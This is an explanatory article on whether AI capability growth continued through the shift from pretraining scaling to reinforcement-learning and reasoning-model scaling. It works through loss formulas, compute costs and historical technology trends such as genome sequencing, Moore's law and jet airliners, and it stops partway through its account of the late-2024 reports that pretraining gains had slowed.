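# Whether AI progress continued across the shift from pretraining to reasoning-model scaling

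## What is being scaled, and three ways to read the record

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. From about 2020 to 2024, companies improved them mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more text and more computing work (compute). In late 2024, several press reports claimed that bigger pretraining runs had begun to bring smaller gains. At about the same time, companies began spending compute in two other ways, on a later training stage that uses reinforcement learning (RL) and on longer "thinking" when the model answers a question. The models kept improving. Researchers disagree about whether this improvement continues the old trend, is a separate trend that followed it, or partly reflects a change in what people measure.

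The dates of the shift are fairly clear. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Headlines about the death of scaling came that autumn, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute, that summer. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research institute Epoch AI, dates the acceleration on Epoch's own index earlier, to April 2024.

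### How a model is made and used

Pretraining starts from a network with random parameters. The developer splits a very large body of text and code into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the network in order. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a formula called the loss then scores how badly the network predicted the actual next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. The developer hopes that regularities learned from one text will help the network predict others. After a great many rounds of prediction and adjustment, the developer has a base model.

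A base model continues text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses, so developers train it further, which is called post-training. They usually show the model examples of good answers first (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply RL, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model has learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

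Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to the finished model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the stronger claim that pretraining creates the intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL only draw out latent abilities, though he grants that newer algorithms can blur the boundary. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that RL "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, which leaves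 more room for RL to add abilities that pretraining did not create.

Test-time compute is the computation used to run the model after training. The whole network runs again for every token of the answer, so 5,000 tokens of thinking take roughly ten times as much compute as 500. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) divides scaling into training-time scaling, which enlarges the model or its data to reduce prediction loss, and test-time scaling, which uses more compute for reasoning before the final answer. RL training doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the developer pays for it during training but most of the computation goes to generating answers.

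### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

Pretraining is one enormous run that the developer does once. RL training is also done once, but it uses compute for different work. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a batch of B tasks with K attempts at each takes roughly K × B times the compute needed to generate and check one answer. Longer chains of thought increase the compute needed for generation. If checking requires running a large suite of software tests, it can take more compute than everything else.

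Companies rarely publish a breakdown of computing by stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives one for a full development pipeline, in which RL took about 1.4 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do this computing. That was 17% of the total, excluding data that the developers had generated separately, which implies a total of about 8 million hours. For the reasoning models in that pipeline, RL took more GPU time than any other part of post-training. One pipeline is weak evidence about the largest companies, whose proportions may be quite different.

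Published figures for "training compute" also tend to leave out the experiments before the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final run, but adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Compute for the final run can therefore fall while total development compute rises.

The cost of answering comes back with every question. If F is the one-off cost of training, n the number of answers the model ever gives and c the compute cost of generating one, then

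cost per answer = F/n + c.

Suppose that training costs $100 million and the model gives 10 billion answers, each costing 0.2 cents to generate. Training adds 1 cent per answer, for a total of 1.2 cents. If the developer doubles the training budget, the total rises to 2.2 cents, but twice as many answers bring it back to 1.2. If the model instead thinks ten times as long, generating each answer costs 2 cents, and more customers will not lower that. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in October 2025 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, arguing that companies cannot recover the cost of longer thinking through volume. Transformer cites an estimate that running models (inference) already took 44% of OpenAI's compute, with the rest going to training and experiments.

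### Log-perplexity, worked by hand

Developers track pretraining progress by testing a model on text held out of its training data. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. Lower is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model that reads "I" might give "really" a probability of 0.5, then "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8 (these probabilities are invented).

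| Correct token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| chocolate | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Sum | | 2.303 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.768 |

Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. In base 2, the same average is 1.11 bits, which Greene shows is the least storage per token needed for the text if both sender and receiver have the model. This is why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor.

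Log-perplexity can mislead in several ways. If another company's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats "really like" as a single token, a model with the same underlying probabilities gives that token 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The sum is still 2.303, but it is now divided by two tokens instead of three, so the log-perplexity rises to 1.151. Zvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* lists differences in tokenizers, data and training among the reasons why scores from different model families are not directly comparable.

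Prediction loss has a floor above zero, because many words could sensibly follow a phrase like "I really like" and no model can be certain which one the writer chose. In the drawbacks listed in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how high this floor is. He expects gains near it to look smaller but matter more. A flattening loss curve might therefore mean that pretraining is becoming less effective, or that it is approaching the best possible prediction.

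Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower log-perplexity at all, as Pachocki also says, and Kaplan similarly notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. A developer could use RL to make a model far better at mathematics without changing its pretraining loss.

### Why the charts use a logarithmic axis

Training compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis partly because its range is so wide. Transformer estimated that if OpenAI had scaled GPT-5 on the same schedule as its earlier models, pretraining would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations, a million times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. On a linear axis, nearly every model would be crowded against the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width.

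The other reason is that the data fall on straight lines when plotted this way. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes the classic finding that the loss on held-out text follows a power law in each of compute, data and parameters, as long as the other two aren't limiting the model. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Test scores often rise in a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "sustained log-linear climbs" in the RL training of its model MAI-Thinking-1, and Ord found the same shape when he plotted scores against the number of tokens a reasoning model writes. He notes that the industry regards this as good scaling behaviour.

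This pattern is also expensive. If a score rises ten points with every tenfold increase in spending, going from $1 million to $10 million adds ten points for an extra $9 million. The next ten points cost an extra $90 million and the ten after that $900 million, though all three steps look identical on the chart.

Many charts put the date on the horizontal axis and leave compute out, which hides the expense altogether. What connects the two kinds of chart is a simple product:

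gain per year = gain per tenfold of compute × tenfolds of compute per year.

A straight line over the years therefore requires spending to keep multiplying, unless better algorithms make up the difference. The line can steepen either because the method improved or because developers began increasing its compute faster.

### Continuing trend, stitched curve, change of metric

The record after 2024 can be read in three ways, which lead to different predictions. On the continuing-trend reading, one measure kept rising along the same line regardless of the method. On the stitched-curve reading, analysts have drawn one line through the results of two methods, each with its own slope, cost and limit. On the change-of-metric reading, what people measure, or what they hold fixed while measuring it, differs before and after the shift.

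| Reading | Slope | Gains from pretraining alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing trend | The same before and after 2024 | May persist or fade, so long as other methods make up the loss | Each step costs the same multiple of the one before as it always did |
| Stitched curve | Usually a trend break (a date at which the slope changes), then a flattening once the new method has caught up in scale | Smaller per tenfold of compute, or on hold while money goes elsewhere | Low at first for RL, then steep; part of it recurs with every answer |
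| Change of metric | Depends on the measure and on what is held fixed | Can continue in log-perplexity while test scores tell another story | Much of the gain disappears when every model gets the same budget per answer |

Slope is the easiest of these to check, but it settles little by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a sensible way to look for a break, which is to fit several candidate curves to the earlier data and see which best predicts the later data. A break would count against a continuing trend on that measure, but finding none would not rule out the stitched curve, because a slowdown in pretraining and a burst of gains from RL could cancel out. Telling these cases apart requires separate figures for the gains from pretraining and for cost.

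The stitched curve arises because RL began as a small part of training. As Ord explains, this let developers enlarge it ten or a hundred times before they doubled total training compute. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining and raise the total from 1.01 to 2 times the pretraining compute. A third tenfold increase raises the total to 11 times. The early increases take little extra compute, but after that RL can grow only about as fast as the company's whole stock of computers.

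This account assumes that the pieces of the curve are separate, but they may not be. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier work fitted scaling laws to pretraining and studied RL scaling without quantifying how the two interact. In its chess experiments, a model's performance after pretraining helped predict its performance after RL at a fixed compute budget. If frontier models behave the same way, a better base model also raises the RL part of the curve, and pretraining can matter a great deal even in years when all the visible gains seem to come from RL. However, the chess setting differs greatly from frontier training, where such experiments cost too much to run systematically.

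The change-of-metric reading can be true alongside either of the others. If a base model scores 40% on a test with 500 tokens per answer, and a reasoning model scores 60% with 5,000 tokens but 44% with 500, the gain is twenty points when answer length is allowed to grow and four when it is fixed. Both figures are correct, but a chart that plots old models with short answers and new models with long ones can lead readers to mistake the whole rise for an improvement at a fixed answer length. Moving from log-perplexity to test scores creates a similar problem, since RL can raise the scores without changing the base model's loss.

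The forecast depends on which reading is right. A continuing trend can be extended for as long as spending keeps growing, but a stitched curve continues only while its newest part does, unless another method takes over. If RL compute grows tenfold a year while it catches up and fourfold a year afterwards, with the same gain from every tenfold, the yearly gain from RL drops by about 40%, since the logarithm of 4 to base 10 is about 0.6. This happens even though RL works as well as before. A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to the time horizon, a measure of the length of task that a model can complete. According to the comment, it is plausible that the recent speed-up came from RL catching up with pretraining in scale. If the catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward only once, by less than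 a year. A forecaster who expects more than that has to count on a new method as well as more compute.

If the metric has changed, the forecaster has to specify a budget, because a model may be able to do a week's work with no limit on price well before one can do it for less than a week's wages.

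## Precedents: technology trends that changed method, changed measure or stopped

Other industries have changed their methods in the middle of a steady trend, long enough ago that the results are known. The cost of reading DNA fell much faster after laboratories switched to a new kind of machine. Chipmakers went on fitting more transistors onto a chip after 2005, but single programs stopped speeding up at the old rate, so whether progress had continued depended on which of the two was measured. Airliners reached roughly their present speed within a few years of the switch from piston engines to jets, and have not become much faster since.

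### DNA sequencing: a new method on an existing measure

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its bases, the chemical letters of DNA. A human genome has about three billion. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funds. Its figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. It reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 the figures come from "second-generation" machines. Most of these read fragments of only 75 to 150 bases, but they read a great many at once. The rows here come from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, which gives the whole series.

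| Date | Machines | Times each base is read | Cost per million bases | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Sanger | 6 | $5,292 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | Sanger | 6 | $397 | $7.15 million |
| January 2008 | Second generation | 10 | $102 | $3.06 million |
| April 2008 | Second generation | 30 | $15.03 | $1.35 million |
| October 2011 | Second generation | 30 | $0.09 | $7,743 |
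| January 2015 | Second generation | 30 | $0.04 | $3,970 |
| October 2015 | Second generation | 30 | $0.014 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | Second generation | 30 | $0.006 | $562 |

The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 20 months under the Sanger method. As a new method replaced it, the cost halved about every five months from October 2007 to October 2011. The next halving took more than three years. A new class of high-volume machine then cut the cost by two-thirds within a few months in 2015, but it did not halve again until early 2020. If the 2007 to 2011 trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $30 by January 2015, but the actual figure was nearly $4,000. The new method beat the old trend, but most of the extra speed came in a period of about four years.

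The column for the number of readings shows how NHGRI joined the two methods. Short fragments are harder to place in the right order than long ones, so a laboratory has to read each base more times to get a usable genome. NHGRI's formula is

cost per genome = 3,000 million bases × times each base is read × cost per million bases.

For October 2007 that gives 3,000 × 6 × $397.09, or $7.15 million, and for April 2008, 3,000 × 30 × $15.03, or $1.35 million. The raw price of a million bases fell 26-fold over those six months, while the price of a genome fell only fivefold. By holding the finished product fixed instead of the raw output, NHGRI accounted for the new machines' main weakness. The way the old and new figures are joined also matters little to the result. If the right number of readings were 60 instead of 30, every later figure would double, which at the pace of those years would delay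 the curve by about five months.

Other parts of the comparison are less exact. The figures after 2008 are based on aligning fragments to an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling one from scratch. They leave out quality control, the development of new technology and most of the data analysis, so a hospital that wants a medical answer pays more than the chart shows. Wetterstrand and LoTempio also point out that for most of the period the laboratories did not sequence the human genomes whose cost the chart gives. NHGRI calculated that cost from the price per million bases of whatever the laboratories were sequencing, which in the early years included the chicken, the chimpanzee and the honeybee.

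Still, the old and new machines can be compared fairly. The laboratories began reporting which machines they used in 2005, and NHGRI often collected figures on new models before they went into production. Sanger sequencing was still improving when the laboratories dropped it, with its cost falling by 32% in its last year on the chart. NHGRI had also chosen its measure before the switch. In 2004, it put the cost of a good draft genome at about $10 million and began a grant programme to reduce it to $100,000 within five years and eventually to $1,000. On NHGRI's own chart, the cost fell below $100,000 in the second half of 2009 and took roughly another decade to reach $1,000.

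### Computation per dollar across five kinds of hardware

Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known claim that progress continues through changes of method. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used electromechanical parts, then relays (electrical switches), vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. On his account, each method gives exponential growth until it reaches its limits, and then another replaces it. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to keep improving anyway.

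Kurzweil drew the line in 2001, when he already knew which machines had succeeded, and "famous" machines are mostly the ones that were good for their time. He also chose the measure then, preferring speed per dollar to the number of transistors because it reflects every kind of ingenuity, from better circuits to better computer design. That preference is reasonable, but a measure that broad will show continuity as long as anything keeps improving. A forecaster can't use it to tell which method will come next or how long the gap before it might be.

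In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus repeated the exercise with far more data. He gathered price and performance figures for 253 devices and estimated how fast the cost of a computation fell in each decade. His rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69% a year means that the cost halves every year.

| Period | Main hardware | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
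|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical, electromechanical | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Tubes, then transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| From 1995 | Microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

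Kurzweil has the cost of computing halving every three years before 1950, but Nordhaus finds a decline before 1945 that he cannot statistically distinguish from zero. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four rounds out of five. Nordhaus's most likely date for the break in the trend is 1944, about when electronics arrived. Later changes of hardware explain little of the pattern. The transition to transistors barely shows in the trend, progress after 1944 was slowest in the years when the microprocessor was introduced, and the rate of progress then more than tripled without a new kind of hardware. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

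Nordhaus's series also joins different measures. He measured machines by how fast they could add up to about 1944, by instructions per second or similar formulas for some decades after that, and by suites of test programs more recently. The first change of measure comes at about the same time as the change in trend, so one could have caused the other. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, the kind of sum his earliest machines could do. By that direct test it was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, against 4.1 × 10^11 in his chained index. These figures are close enough to rule out the change of measure as the cause of the 1940s break. He warns that the figures before 1945 may be wrong by a factor of three, but the later improvement is in the trillions.

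### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

One of Kurzweil's five methods, the shrinking of transistors on a silicon chip, has a much better documented history, because Gordon Moore, who described the trend, also broke it down into its parts. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains the trend in terms of cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes more chips faulty. At any date, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at about 50 in 1965, said that it was doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

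Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the number of components per chip had doubled about every year. But he now plotted the most complex chips on sale, dropping his earlier condition that the cost per component be at its lowest. He then split the growth since 1959 into its sources.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
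|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Together | about 65,000 | 16 |

The biggest source was cleverness in design, which mostly meant leaving less of the chip's surface to insulation and wiring. Moore argued that the best designs had almost exhausted this source and could gain at most another factor of four from it. The other two sources alone had given 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. He forecast that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Nordhaus, like many others, gives the revised figure as 18 months, but the figure in Moore's paper is two years.

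Moore's revision is a rare case of someone predicting a change of slope, and he could do it because he had measured each part of the trend separately. The total had followed a straight line for 16 years, with no sign that its largest part was about to run out. The Computer History Museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry adopted it as a target and organised its research to meet it, so the later record is harder to use as evidence. A trend that companies have agreed to maintain may last longer than one that nobody is trying to maintain.

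Shrinking a transistor used to bring a second benefit, which Moore had already noticed in 1965: a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974, and engineers named the effect Dennard scaling. It starts from a formula that the computer scientist John Hennessy uses in his slides, Hennessy (2020):

power = frequency × C × V².

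C is capacitance, roughly the charge the transistor has to move each time it switches at a given voltage, and V is the voltage. Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 times its previous length.

1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value.
3. The engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7, which keeps the electric field inside the smaller transistor the same.
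4. The transistor switches faster, so the clock, which sets how many steps the chip takes per second, can run 1.4 times as fast.
5. Power per transistor becomes 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², which is about half.

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power, uses the same total power. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much switching per second without getting hotter.

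Dennard scaling depended on the voltage continuing to fall. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leak grows very quickly as designers lower the voltage at which they switch on. Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower it much, and by about 2012 almost nothing of Dennard scaling remained. With the voltage fixed, power per transistor in step 5 becomes 1.4 × 0.7 × 1, about the same as before, so twice as many transistors need twice the power. Even at the same clock speed, the chip would need 1.4 times the power. At fixed power, the gain per generation therefore drops from 2.8 times to 1.4 at best. A conference speaker quoted by the computing news site insideHPC gave nearly the same figures for real chips, a fall from 2.8 to about 1.3.

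Transistor counts kept growing by large multiples. An Intel Pentium 4 of 2005 had fewer than 200 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies have used to train AI models, has about 80 billion. Part of that increase comes from the H100 being about six times as large, and in 2018 the industry was already roughly 15-fold behind Moore's two-year schedule. Clock speeds, by contrast, leveled off. The median in Nordhaus's data rose tenfold from the 1990s to the years 2000–2006, and the 2005 Pentium 4 ran at 3 GHz, but two decades later ordinary desktop processors still have base speeds around 3 or 4 GHz, with short bursts above that.

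As a result, the speed of a single program grew more slowly. Hennessy and the computer scientist David Patterson track the best score each year for a single processor core on SPECint, a standard set of test programs. It grew by about 50% a year from 1986 to about 2002, doubling every 20 months or so. By the late 2010s it was growing by a few per cent a year, and at 3% a doubling takes 23 years. Chipmakers began putting several cores on one chip, which helps only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

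Before 2005, people could use "Moore's law" to mean transistor count, clock speed or software speed without distinguishing them, because all three rose together. Afterwards, Moore's law still held for transistor count but not for the speed most buyers had wanted from it. People who track AI face the same possibility of a change in metric whenever they let one measure stand in for several.

### Airliner speed: a jump and then a plateau

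The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The last big piston airliners of the 1950s flew at about 350. They could not have gone much faster, because a propeller wastes power once its tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines have no such propeller, and Boeing's 707 began carrying passengers in 1958 at about 570 miles an hour. Had speeds kept growing at the average percentage rate between the DC-3 and the 707, they would have reached about 7,000 miles an hour by 2011, but the Boeing 787, which entered service that year, cruises at about 560.

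Jet engines made airliners fast enough to meet a new limit. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft passes about 85% of the speed of sound, which is about 660 miles an hour at cruising height. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, many countries restricted its sonic boom over land, and only two airlines ever bought it. Passengers would not pay enough for the extra speed, so manufacturers worked on fuel use, noise and size instead. Since the first jets, fuel burned per seat has fallen steadily, by well over half, while cruising speed has stayed about the same.

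### Four checks for a claimed continuation

These histories suggest what to ask when someone draws one line through two methods.

- **Do the old and new methods overlap in time on one measure?** If they do, anyone can compare them directly. If they don't, the join depends on a conversion that somebody chose, like NHGRI's 6 and 30 readings per base, and a reader should work out how far the line moves under a different choice.
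- **Does the old method still improve?** Sanger sequencing was getting cheaper up to the end, so laboratories left it for something better. Piston airliners were close to their limit, and once the industry had moved to jets, all further gains in speed depended on how much room jets had left.
- **Is cost held fixed?** Dollars per genome has the cost built in. Transistors per chip does not, and a company can raise the figure by making a larger and more expensive chip.
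- **Did someone choose the measure before the shift?** NHGRI's target dates from 2004 and Moore's first claim from 1965. Kurzweil picked his measure with the whole century in view.

| Case | Overlap | Old method still improving | Cost held fixed | Measure chosen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the costs left out | Yes |
| Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's computation per dollar | Mostly | Barely, before 1945 | Yes | No |
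| Chips after 2005 | Yes | Transistor count yes, clock speed no | No | Yes for the count |
| Airliner speed | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |

A claimed continuation that fails the check on overlap or choice of measure may not be a single trend. One that fails the cost check may still be a real trend, but one driven by spending. None of the four checks shows how long a trend will last. Genome sequencing does best on all four, yet its cost stopped falling quickly after 2011. The switch from piston engines to jets clearly produced a jump in aircraft speed, but it was nearly the last such jump.

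The cases can't show how often each outcome happens either. There are only four, each chosen to illustrate a particular outcome, and two concern the same industry. Even in a random sample, one trend stopping out of four would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 80%. Trends that lasted for decades are also more likely to have been recorded than those that ended after a few years, so a collection of famous curves probably overstates how often progress survives a change of method. A usable estimate would need a list of technologies compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

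## 2020 to early 2025: pretraining gains and the reports that they had slowed

By 2024, AI companies could use formulas fitted to hundreds of smaller pretraining runs to estimate how far a larger one would lower a model's prediction loss (its log-perplexity). The predicted gains are modest and shrink as models grow. When the press reported disappointing runs at three companies in late 2024, it was therefore unclear whether the runs had fallen short of these predictions or only of people's hopes.

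### Two formulas for the loss

Jared Kaplan was working with OpenAI when he helped produce the best-known early formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. If the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text, they found, the loss L depends on the compute C as

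L = (C₀ / C)^0.05.

C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokenizer. Using 100 times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79, which reduces it by about a fifth. Another 100-fold increase reduces the remaining loss by the same fraction. Using 10 times as much compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Diminishing returns were therefore part of the law from the start, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. They added that the curve had to level off as the loss neared its floor. They estimated that the formula would fail at or before roughly 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, at a loss of about 1.7. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above that range.

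Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of text. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the floor. The middle term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a developer can only buy a larger model by training it on less text.

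The two teams disagree about how to make that trade. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's team blames the difference partly on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the training algorithm shrinks its adjustments. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

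Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives these values for both models and for a hypothetical successor to Chinchilla with ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
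|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

On this formula, 100 times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 6%, compared with a fifth on Kaplan's formula. The predictions differ because Kaplan's formula leaves out the floor. The part of the loss above the floor halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. The claim that a model "followed the scaling law" is therefore ambiguous unless the law is specified, and at these sizes the two predictions differ by more than the gain under dispute.

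Later work broadly supports Hoffmann's result. Developers often use a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows where it comes from. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. With an exponent of 0.35, that ratio is 20 when the data constant is 2.85 times the size constant. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other teams have confirmed that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate, though one found that better data lowers the best ratio. These findings don't establish that the formula holds at 100 times the scale. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another.

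Both formulas predict only the loss, not how well a model does on particular tasks. Chinchilla predicted ordinary web text only about 3% better than Gopher, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. No formula predicted which scores would improve. Until then, a lower loss had brought better results on useful tasks, but this was only an observed pattern, and Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether it would continue.

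### A hundredfold per generation

OpenAI historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT, according to Epoch AI. The company doesn't publish the figures, so outsiders estimate them from leaks and hardware. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow estimates GPT-4's training compute in two ways and gets about the same figure. If the model used 280 billion parameters at a time and trained on 13 trillion tokens, as reported, training took 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or 2.2 × 10^25 operations. If it ran on 25,000 chips for three months at a third of their top speed, as also reported, the total is 2.0 × 10^25.

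| Model | Release | Estimated pretraining operations | Multiple of the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 to 2.5 × 10^25 | about 80 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 2.5 × 10^26 | 10 |

People who used GPT-3 and then GPT-4 saw an enormous improvement, which shaped their expectations for the next model. Only part of it came from pretraining. GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback, unlike the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had improved its data and algorithms. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

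### Three reports in November 2024

The first report came from The Information, a technology news site, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its main passages. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion told The Information that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks and perhaps no better at coding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text, and the company had set up a "Foundations Team" in response. Orion had trained partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and one employee saw a risk that it would come to resemble those models.

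*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that anonymous staff also said Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The rest of the run only quadrupled its compute, which lowers the loss by about 7% on Kaplan's formula. The last part of a run usually lowers the loss somewhat more than this, because the learning rate comes down towards the end, but either formula would still lead a developer to expect slow improvement at that stage.

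The strongest statement by a named person came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years an advocate of scaling. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but gave no figures (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He had inside knowledge but also a commercial interest in the claim, because he had left OpenAI earlier that year to found Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative. Three other people told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to beat GPT-4. The article also mentions hardware failures during long runs, a lack of electricity, and the exhaustion of easily accessible data.

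Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral republished, covered three companies:

- **OpenAI.** Two people said that Orion had finished an initial round of training in September and missed the company's desired performance. It struggled with coding questions it hadn't trained on, and insiders thought it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
- **Google.** Three people said that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations.
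- **Anthropic.** The release of Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, had slipped. One person said that it did better than its predecessor on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and its cost.

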